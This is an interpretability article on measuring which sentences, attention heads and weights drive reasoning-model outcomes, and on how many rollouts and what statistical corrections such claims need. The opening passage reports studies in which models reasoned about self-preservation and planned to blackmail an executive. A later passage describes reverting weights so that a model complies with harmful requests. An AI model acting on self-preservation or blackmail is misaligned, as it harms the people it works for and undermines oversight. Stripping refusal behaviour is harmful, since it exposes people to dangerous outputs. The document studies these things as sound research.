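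One basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the outcomes after that sentence with the outcomes after a replacement that means something different. It gave similar values to every type of sentence, partly because the idea in the original sentence often returned later in the chain.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistent an idea is by resampling from the sentence that expresses it and searching the new text for the sentence closest to the original. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from that point, repeating until the idea no longer returns. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts. Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that survival comes first, lasted only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type.

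A second measure of importance uses only the continuations in which a sentence's idea never reappears. By this measure, sentences that form a plan had the largest effects. Sentences about self-preservation had almost none, scoring between 0.001 and 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

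The large effect of plans may come partly from how the continuations were selected. Selecting continuations that never mention a plan to threaten the executive is different from preventing the model from mentioning one, because in those continuations the model probably decided against blackmail for some other reason. The small effect of self-preservation is harder to explain this way, since such selection would normally make an effect look larger.

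Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. These insertions had little effect on the outcome. For comparison, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept one with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour.

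A reasoning model has no memory of how a sentence got into its chain, so identical wording would have identical effects. The difference must come from how well the sentence fits the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that seemed out of place. The share of insertions that left the nearby reasoning unchanged shows the same pattern in the two decision scenarios, but not in mathematics:

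| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics, the resampled sentences were the most likely to have no local effect, although their average effect, on a scale of 0 to 5, was the largest by a small margin. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. There is therefore good evidence that artificial edits understate a sentence's influence in these decisions, but not in reasoning in general.

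Another experiment in the paper suits gradient attribution better. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time. The model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer as the portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Deleting a single sentence would miss most of such a gradual influence, whereas the score-function estimator adds up small influences over all the tokens.

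### Comparing resampling with attention

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the same kind of resampling to mathematics problems and compared the results with measurements inside the model. They chose 10 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 rollouts that kept it with 100 that replaced it, and ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original.

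In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence after its opening, the model proposed converting the number to decimal as a check, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would not reveal its importance, because the sentence contains no part of the answer and matters only through what the model writes next.

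Bogdan and colleagues then compared the resampling results with two internal measures. The first uses what they call receiver heads, which are attention heads that focus strongly on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. For the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the predictions for later sentences changed. The correlation with resampling was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

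These correlations are consistent but weak. The second measure is positive in 19 of the 20 chains, but even the largest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because the resampling results are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention isolates direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and that they had not properly accounted for error correction or for steps that the model could reach by several independent routes.

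Both studies measure the effects of sentences, so neither can directly confirm an attribution to a neuron or a head. Sentence effects could still help estimate a unit's effect. If removing a unit makes the decimal check 5 percentage points less likely, and the check raises accuracy by 40 points, the unit adds about 2 points of accuracy through that sentence. Resampling measures the check's effect on accuracy, but measuring the unit's effect on the check requires an intervention on the unit. The unit may also influence dozens of other sentences, or pass information to later positions through attention without changing any sentence.

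### Ablating heads while the model writes

Bogdan and colleagues did run one such intervention. They ablated heads throughout generation on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 runs per problem. Without any ablation, the model was correct 64.1% of the time:

| Heads ablated, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

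Bogdan and colleagues found that ablating 128 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads they chose. Ablating receiver heads had a significantly different effect from ablating random heads only when they ablated 512, more than a quarter of the model's heads. They suggest that the model has many chances to correct errors and compensate during a long chain.

If removing 7% of the heads has no clear effect, the effect of removing any single one is probably tiny. Checking a gradient ranking one head at a time would then mean looking for differences too small to measure with a reasonable number of rollouts. Heads can also be ablated in groups, but the results include interactions between heads as well as their individual effects.

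In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) reached a similar result with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 school-level word problems from the SVAMP dataset. They ran each problem once with a prompt that encouraged a chain of thought and once with a prompt that asked for the answer directly. They then copied the output of each attention head, at each token of the chain, into the direct-answer run.

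Patching many heads together moved the direct answer meaningfully towards the answer given after a chain of thought, but patching any single head did not. To choose the heads, the researchers sorted the chain's tokens by part of speech, took the three most influential heads for each part of speech and merged the lists. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect.

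The word "sequential" describes where the activations come from. Every patch goes in just after the words "The answer is", so the model never writes a chain of thought while patched. The experiment shows that the heads carry useful information to the answer, but it doesn't test whether the effect of a patch early in a chain would last through the model's later corrections.

Dura and colleagues' ablation test does cover whole chains. Setting the selected heads to zero at every generated token reduced correct answers from 21 out of 32 to none, while ablating random heads left 12. Ablating heads selected by their response to *random* activations left only 4 or 9, depending on the selection measure, so some of the damage seems to come from choosing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The ablated models also stopped following the answer format, copied material from the example in the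 prompt and produced garbled numbers, so the score of zero doesn't mean that the ablation removed only reasoning.

### Gradients through sampled text

Neither ablation experiment chose its heads with a gradient. Arora and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they extended their learned scores to outcomes that depend on sampled text. They wanted to find which of the weight changes from instruction tuning make a model refuse harmful requests. At each step, they undid some of the changes, sampled answers from the altered model, graded them with a separate model, and updated the scores with a policy gradient. The answers must come from the altered model for the gradient to be unbiased.

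They compared this with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that picks random points on the path, using the same loss. Each method chose 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to return to their base values:

| | Original model | Expected Gradients | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 2.6 | 59.5 | 84.0 |
| Following detailed instructions | 74.7 | 47.5 | 71.7 |
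| School mathematics | 81.0 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

The gradient found weights that affect refusal, but also many that the model needs for following instructions. Repeated optimisation separated the two groups much better. This is evidence that a gradient through sampled text can guide a search, though a single averaged gradient should not be treated as the final ranking. However, the experiment attributes refusal to weights rather than activations, and the outcome depends on ordinary answers rather than long chains of reasoning.

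In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on tokens in longer reasoning. They scored each token in two ways: by replacing it with a blank and measuring the change in the model's distribution over final answers, and by approximating that change with a gradient. As a reference, they replaced each token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the chain greedily, and recorded whether a correct answer became wrong.

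Over 500 chains, the replacement score found the most of these decisive tokens, the gradient came second, and both did much better than ranking tokens by entropy. Both scores partly predict what happens when the model rewrites the rest of the chain, even though they hold it fixed. However, the reference is a single greedy continuation, and a token can change one continuation without changing the average outcome.

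### Butterfly effects

A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's proposal thought the method might work, but worried that gradients would be a poor approximation for long chains because these contain so many butterfly effects, where changing one early word can send the whole chain in another direction. This concern is separate from redundancy and saturation.

Garriga-Alonso replied that if the system is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the expected outcome. He added that the average effect of a neuron might be much less chaotic than the estimate of its gradient. In that case, rerunning the model many times with and without the neuron could give a less noisy answer.

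The first reply is weaker than it needs to be. Chaos makes an individual chain hard to explain, but we can still measure an average over many chains. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, however sensitive the chain is to small changes. Four hundred rollouts therefore give the model's accuracy on a question with a standard error of at most 0.025, even if nobody could predict any one of them.

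The second reply seems right about noise. In the toy chain of 1,000 coin-flip tokens, the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 7.7 per rollout with a baseline, while the difference between one run with a unit and one without it has a standard deviation of about 0.70 in the 60-versus-50 example. Reruns also measure the ablation's effect directly, so they include saturation and the model's later corrections. Their drawback is the compute needed to repeat them for every unit.

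But even when the average is smooth, the gradient may not predict the effect of an ablation. In the toy chain, where the answer is right whenever more than half of the 1,000 tokens come out as 1, accuracy is a smooth function of the tokens' logits, with a slope of 6.3. Lowering every logit by 0.1 reduces accuracy from 49% to 5%, a loss of 44 points, while the slope predicts a loss of 63. Lowering every logit by 1 reduces accuracy to practically zero, while the slope predicts an impossible loss of 630 points.

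The commenter's worry therefore still applies, but in a different form. Many small influences can add up over a long chain to a very steep slope. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a steep slope can continue for only a short distance. In general, the slope can be as large as half the standard deviation of $S$, which grows with the square root of the number of uncertain tokens. The range over which a gradient is useful may shrink accordingly.

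A researcher can check this for a few units by rerunning the model with the gate at, say, 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. If accuracy falls in a straight line, the gradient predicts the effect of removing the unit well. If most of the drop comes between 1 and 0.9, the gradient overestimates that effect, and if most of it comes near 0, the gradient underestimates it.

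## How stable the selected components are

Researchers usually study or alter only the units with the largest attribution scores, such as the top 5% of neurons. A slightly wrong score is still informative, but the error can move a unit near the cutoff into or out of the selection.

### Why a list is less stable than its scores

Suppose a researcher keeps the 100 highest-scoring units, and the 100th and 101st have scores of 0.050 and 0.049. An error of just over 0.001 is enough to swap them. In a large model, hundreds of units may have scores this close to the cut-off, and each repeat of the attribution ranks them in a different order.

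The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one list. Two lists of 100 units that share 80 contain 120 different units in total, so their index is 0.67. They would have to share 89 to reach 0.80.

A simple model shows how quickly the index falls. Let the true attributions follow a normal distribution, let each repeat add independent normal noise, and keep the top 5% of units:

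| Correlation between the scores of two repeats | Share of the list that stays the same | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 88% | 0.79 |

More than a third of the list changes between repeats at a correlation of 0.90, even though noise accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the scores and a plot of one repeat against the other would look reassuring. Lists from real attributions may change less, because a few units sometimes score far higher than the rest and stay on every list. The Jaccard index counts those units the same as the ones near the cut-off.

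The index also depends on the length of the lists. Two unrelated lists would score 0.03 if each held 5% of the units, but 0.33 if each held half of them. A fair test therefore includes random lists of the same length. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran such a test on circuits found with different but equally defensible settings, for one model and one task. On its measure of instability, the circuits scored 0.27 and random ones scored 0.42, so the circuits carried information even though they changed with the settings.

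### Instability without any sampled text

The most detailed measurements come from tasks in which the model predicts a single token without sampling a chain of thought. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), it was often larger than the mean. EAP involves no random draws, so the extra variation must come from approximation errors that differ between prompts. The ratio is also higher because EAP gives lower averages than exact patching.

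Averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 3% of the mean, even for an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean. That is precise enough for an edge far above the cut-off, but perhaps not for one close to it.

To see how the variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 datasets from the original one, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like the one about John and Mary, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. These are the average Jaccard indices between the resulting circuits:

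| | Recipient | Verb agreement | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The overall average is 0.561. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, a threshold they describe as tentative. Only one of the eight combinations meets it. In the normal model above, meeting it requires a correlation of about 0.99 between repeats. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, already reports an average index, but over only three resampled datasets.

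Changing some settings had a much larger effect than using new data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit for the recipient task had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. Both disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so neither explained much. The later-year task gives stronger evidence, because its circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts. There, changing how the method averages scores and which activations it patches in reduced the overlap to 0.086. Part of this disagreement comes from the difference in size, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36, but these two shared only three edges.

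The circuits may still share a stable core. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small using varied settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues did not test open-ended generation, but methods that sample chains of thought are likely to produce less stable lists of components than the methods they did test. These methods also average scores over a limited set of questions and apply a cutoff, and their scores vary between rollouts as well as between questions.

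A researcher can run the same test on chains by resampling questions together with their stored rollouts. This covers both sources of variation without generating new text, but it somewhat overstates stability. All the resampled datasets come from the same rollouts, so chance variation in those rollouts affects every list. If every true attribution were zero, the scores from two resampled datasets would still correlate at about 0.5, and the top 5% would overlap at 0.14 instead of 0.03. Repeating the attribution with fresh questions and fresh chains avoids this problem.

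Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.790 with newly generated datasets, although by this reasoning fresh data should give lower overlaps than resampled data. For Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the circuits' outputs also differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts with resampled data, but on only 15% with new data. The two experiments probably differed in more than their data, perhaps in the size of the circuits, so their overlaps are hard to compare.

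### A better formula, and what it can't fix

Part of the instability comes from the integrated-gradient formula itself. Let $a^k$ be an edge's activation after $k$ of the $K$ equal steps in which EAP-IG blends the two prompts, and $g^k$ the gradient of the result with respect to it. The edge's score is then

$$(a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

But equal steps in the prompt's embeddings don't produce equal steps in an activation deep inside the network. Conductance, which Wu and colleagues use instead, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves during that step:

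$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Wu and colleagues give an example in which an activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The true effect is 2/3, and conductance gives exactly that. Integrated gradients multiplies a total movement of 5/3 by an average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge has a true effect of 1, which both formulas get right, so integrated gradients puts the two edges in the wrong order. (The scores printed in the paper are three times too large, but the order is the same.)

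Wu and colleagues tested stability on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. Across these sets, circuits built with conductance overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more, and they preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. The evidence for greater stability comes from these experiments, because the paper's theorem shows only that conductance ranks edges correctly in simple sums.

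Using conductance would not change the results of Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG). IPG scales the activations themselves in ten equal steps, so every $a^{k+1} - a^k$ is the same and the two formulas are equivalent. Conductance could in principle help a method that blended prompts and sampled new chains at each setting. But the activation at step 200 of each chain might then belong to a different word, so there would be no clear way to measure how far it had moved.

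The selected components vary with the prompt, whichever formula is used. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, prompts built from the same template had similar circuits, while prompts from different templates sometimes had circuits with almost nothing in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had an overlap of only 0.126, although both prompts test verb agreement. Using the first circuit on the second prompt pushed the model towards the wrong verb form.

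Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. Reasoning models may have this problem within a single question, because one chain may solve an equation by algebra and the next by trying numbers. An average over all the chains is still well defined, but it may not describe any single mechanism.

Grouping the chains by method before averaging can hide what a unit does. If a unit raises accuracy by making the model choose algebra more often, that effect disappears when the researcher compares algebra chains only with other algebra chains. Grouping the *questions* by type avoids this, because the unit can't change the question.

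Wu and colleagues trace another kind of variation to the score that measures how well a circuit works. This variation affects how good a circuit appears, not which edges it contains. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can take extreme values when the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 0.50 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 0.45 and −0.04. The circuit falls short by 0.05 both times, but the relative errors are 10% and 500%, which average 255%. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives an error of about 20% here. The same precaution makes sense for reasoning models whenever someone expresses a unit's effect as a share of a total effect on accuracy, because that total may be tiny on very easy or very hard questions.

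### When identical runs disagree

Repeating the run with the same questions, weights and random seeds can still select different components. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that common software changes this order depending on how many requests it processes together. On a shared server, the result of one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using it.

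Matteson measured how much this affects the credit given to individual tokens. In the experiments described earlier, the sign of a token's effect differed between identical repeats in 9–23% of cases. Those repeats started from the internal state that the model had stored while writing. When Matteson instead deleted that state and fed the text back in with the same random seeds, as published methods usually feed it back in, the disagreement rose by 14 to 28 percentage points.

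Matteson then selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction and compared the selections:

| | Different sign, identical repeat | Different sign, text fed back in | Jaccard index, identical repeat | Jaccard index, text fed back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
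| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy continuation | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 continuations | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of these disagreements are small. With four continuations from each token and four from its alternative, an estimate can only be a multiple of 0.25 and is often exactly zero, and Matteson counts even a change from 0 to 0.25 as a change of sign. At most 6.2% of estimates switched between positive and negative. In the main experiment, feeding the text back in changed the average estimate by only −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averages over many tokens are therefore fairly reliable, but selections are less so because many estimates lie within 0.25 of the threshold.

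Batch-invariant kernels, in the last row, are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests the computer handles. Matteson tested them at 395 tokens, and every estimate matched exactly. They slow generation, however. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. Matteson's experiments cover only school mathematics problems and tokens about which the model was uncertain. Matteson discloses developing a tool that saves a model's internal state, but recommends batch-invariant kernels as the first choice.

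Rounding matters most to someone replaying a particular chain. If it changes the token chosen in one close draw, the rest of the text diverges and is in effect a new sample. This adds little noise to an attribution that already averages over many independent chains. Batch-invariant kernels make a run repeatable, so two runs with the same seeds will select identical units. Other seeds might still select different units, so a stability test needs to vary the seeds.

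Greedy decoding does not guarantee repeatable results, because a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS also warns in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that a temperature of zero does not make SGLang's output repeatable by default.

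Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that near-ties are common in reasoning models. They ran greedy decoding with 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Across these, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems out of 30. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format reduced this almost to zero. Even then, greedy decoding gives only one chain per question, and the attribution depends on the accidental wording of that chain.

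### Sampling with one program and differentiating with another

Rounding can also bias a gradient when one program generates the chains and another computes the gradients, because the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that the average difference was small, but that the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one example, the first program generated "that" after "The problem states", while the program that computed the gradients gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

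Let $q$ be the probabilities in the program that samples and $p$ those in the program that differentiates. The scores $s$ come from $p$, so they average zero over draws from $p$ but generally not over draws from $q$. Let $\bar{s}$ be their average under $q$. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split a token's expected contribution, given the text before it, into two parts:

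$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)$$

The covariance is the useful signal. The other part, which they call drift, appears even if the token has no effect on the outcome.

Subtracting the average outcome for the question doesn't remove drift, because the expected outcome changes as the chain develops. In the toy chain of 1,000 tokens, accuracy is 90% after a good first token and 30% after a bad one, with an average of 60%. Suppose the sampling program gives each later 1 a probability of 0.501 after a good first token, while the other program gives it 0.500, and the two agree after a bad one. Each of the 999 irrelevant tokens then has an average score of 0.001 in the half of the chains that start well, where the expected outcome is 0.3 above the baseline. The total drift is $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.999$, or about 0.15, which doubles the estimate. A few hundred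 rollouts would not reveal this, because the noise in each is about fifty times as large.

A standard correction weights each token by $p/q$. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of reaching the text before it. The whole-chain ratio described earlier corrects both, but *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that it becomes extreme in long responses.

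Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract $\bar{s}$ from each token's score. This removes the drift without random weights, although the covariance still comes from the sampling program's distribution. The sampling program has to record the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at each step, and the correction then fits into the usual backward pass. It should work equally well for gradients with respect to a unit's gate instead of the model's weights.

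The mismatch can have large effects on training. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. Its accuracy was 46.5% when the two programs nearly matched and 26.4% when the sampler used a coarser 8-bit format. Subtracting the average score brought accuracy back to 46.5%. Attribution is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't update the model, so errors can't build up over repeated updates.

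However, Li, Zhou and Lan also found that the numerical difference between the programs stayed roughly constant during training. If it is just as constant in attribution, every repeat with the same two programs will have much the same bias, and the Jaccard index can be high despite it. Reducing the mismatch itself is safer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by switching to a 16-bit format with finer rounding, and Thinking Machines made the two programs' results identical to the last bit. Passing the sampled tokens between programs as token IDs also matters, because converting them to text and back can produce different tokens, and the gradient would then be computed for tokens that the model never sampled.

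## How many sampled chains a conclusion needs

Sampling more rollouts is the obvious remedy when repeated attributions disagree. The number needed depends on the claim, because showing that a unit helps at all takes far fewer rollouts than showing that it helps more than another unit.

### The basic formula

Let $V$ be the variance of an estimate made from a single rollout, and $\delta$ the size of the effect a researcher wants to detect. The number of rollouts she needs is

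$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

The first $z$ sets the risk of a false positive and is 1.96 for a risk of 5%. The second sets the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ if it exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The square of their sum is then 7.85. Halving the effect quadruples the number of rollouts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this standard formula to plan comparisons between language models.

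If she only wants to measure the effect to within $\pm h$, the power term drops out and a 95% interval takes $n = 1.96^2\,V/h^2$ rollouts. For an interval of ±0.05 around the true slope of 0.15, the variances of the toy case give these counts:

| Tokens in the chain | Plain outcome | Outcome minus a baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 230,000 | 92,000 |

She could instead ablate the unit and rerun the model, comparing a group of rollouts with the unit to a group without it. If the ablation shifts the decisive token's logit by 1, accuracy rises from 60% to 74% when the unit was harmful and falls to 46% when it was helpful. Measuring the difference to within ±0.05 takes about 670 rollouts per group in the first case and about 750 in the second. The second case needs more because outcomes vary most when accuracy is near 50%. Both counts are the same whether the chain has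 one token or 10,000, since each rollout contributes only a 0 or a 1.

### A version for each claim

The next table applies the formula to five kinds of claim. It sets $V$ to 60 for the gradient, as in the toy chain of 1,000 tokens with a baseline, and to 0.49 for the difference between two reruns, as in the 60-versus-50 example.

| Claim about a unit | Formula | Gradient rollouts | Reruns per arm |
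|---|---|---|---|
| Its effect is positive (true effect 0.15) | $7.85\,V/0.15^2$ | 21,000 | 170 |
| Its effect is known to within ±0.05 | $3.84\,V/0.05^2$ | 92,000 | 750 |
| It matters more than another unit (by 0.05) | $7.85\,V_{\text{diff}}/0.05^2$ | 377,000 | 1,500 |
| It belongs in the top set (0.05 above the cut-off) | $7.85\,V/0.05^2$ | 188,000 | 1,500 |
| It has no effect larger than 0.05 | $8.56\,V/0.05^2$ | 205,000 | 1,700 |

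For a comparison of two units, $V_{\text{diff}}$ is the variance of the difference between their estimates. The table assumes that the two gradients have independent errors, which makes $V_{\text{diff}}$ twice $V$. But both gradients come from the same rollouts, and if the units affect the same tokens in similar ways, much of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, 38,000 rollouts would be enough. With reruns, the researcher can compare the two ablated models directly, without running the intact one.

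No number of rollouts is enough to determine, for every unit, whether it belongs in a top set. Separating the neighbours in the earlier example, which score 0.050 and 0.049, would take nearly a billion gradient rollouts at this noise level. It is more practical to name the units clearly above the cut-off and describe those near it as undecided.

A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that a unit has *no* effect, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. With 100 rollouts per arm, a test would miss a true drop from 60% to 50% about 70% of the time. To support a claim of no effect, the researcher has to set bounds beforehand on how large an effect still counts as none, and then show that the effect lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such equivalence bounds in advance. The 8.56 in the table comes from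 requiring two tests to succeed, one against each bound, when the true effect is zero.

Real effects may be much smaller than these. Bogdan and colleagues saw no significant change after ablating 128 attention heads together, so a single head might well change accuracy by a percentage point or less. Detecting a one-point change takes about 38,000 reruns per arm.

### When gradients need fewer rollouts than reruns

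In these tables, reruns need far fewer rollouts than gradients to test one unit, but every unit needs its own ablated arm, while one set of gradient rollouts covers all units. Testing $K$ units by ablation takes $K + 1$ arms, because the units can share one intact arm. At 670 rollouts per arm, ablation needs more rollouts than the gradient's 92,000 only above roughly 140 units, or roughly 120 at 750 per arm.

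Reruns for all 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder would take about 16 million rollouts, nearly 180 times as many as the gradient. Li and colleagues say they use gradients on long chains because repeated counterfactual runs require so much computation.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many uncertain tokens a unit influences:

| Uncertain tokens the unit influences | Gradient rollouts for ±0.05 | Units at which gradients start to need fewer |
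|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 2 |
| 200 | 18,000 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | 92,000 | about 140 |
| 4,000 | 369,000 | about 550 |

Using a gradient may therefore make sense for a feature that fires at a few positions, even when there are few candidates to test. For a neuron that is active throughout a long chain, it makes sense only if there are hundreds of others to test.

These counts assume one question, a baseline known in advance, and uncertain tokens that are each a coin flip whose logit the unit shifts at a rate of 1. They also treat an error of 0.05 in the slope as equivalent to an error of 0.05 in the effect of an ablation, though the slope and the effect can differ. Counting only rollouts slightly understates the gradient's compute, because each of its rollouts also needs a backward pass. Giving the shared intact arm more rollouts than each ablated arm makes reruns more efficient and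 moves the break-even point above 200 units.

Integrating along a path doesn't have to take more rollouts than a single gradient. If the noise is similar at five gate settings, 20,000 rollouts at each setting give an average slope as precise as the slope from 100,000 rollouts at one setting.

Better advantage estimates would make gradients more competitive. Using a perfect running prediction of the outcome as a baseline would reduce the rollouts needed from 92,000 to about 58,000 and lower the break-even point to about 85 units. Scoring each chain by the probability of a correct answer would lower these figures to 35,000 rollouts and 50 units. With the exact advantage of every token, the toy case needs one rollout and gradients are never worse.

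But estimating those advantages also takes computation. The earlier scheme with nine continuations at each of 50 steps would reduce the count to about 15,000 rollouts, but each would require as many extra tokens as 230 complete chains, making the total equivalent to about 3.4 million rollouts. A learned value network would take much less computation, if it could identify the tokens that matter.

### Testing thousands of units at once

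A false-positive rate of 5% is reasonable when testing one feature but too high when testing 24,576. If 1% of the features had a real effect and the test had 80% power, it would find about 200 of them, along with about 1,200 features that have no effect. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that, for an autoencoder with 32,000 features, most discoveries may be false without a correction for multiple testing.

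The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 24,576 features, this raises the first $z$ from 1.96 to 4.75 and the squared sum from 7.85 to 31.3, so testing them all at 80% power takes about four times as many rollouts as testing one. The increase is small for so many tests because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. In the toy case, detecting a slope of 0.15 takes about 83,000 rollouts instead of 21,000, and the same rollouts still serve all the features. With reruns, each of the 24,577 arms needs about four times as many rollouts.

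Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who only wants a list for further study may accept some wrong entries and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. If 1% of the features mattered, all to the same degree, this would take about two and a half times as many rollouts as a single test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni. It applies the correction to every comparison, including any the user didn't plan to report.

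*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses another method, knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them but carry no extra information about the outcome. A feature is selected only if it outperforms its copy, which limits the share of features chosen by chance. But a feature can predict the outcome without causing it, so passing this test doesn't show what ablating the feature would do.

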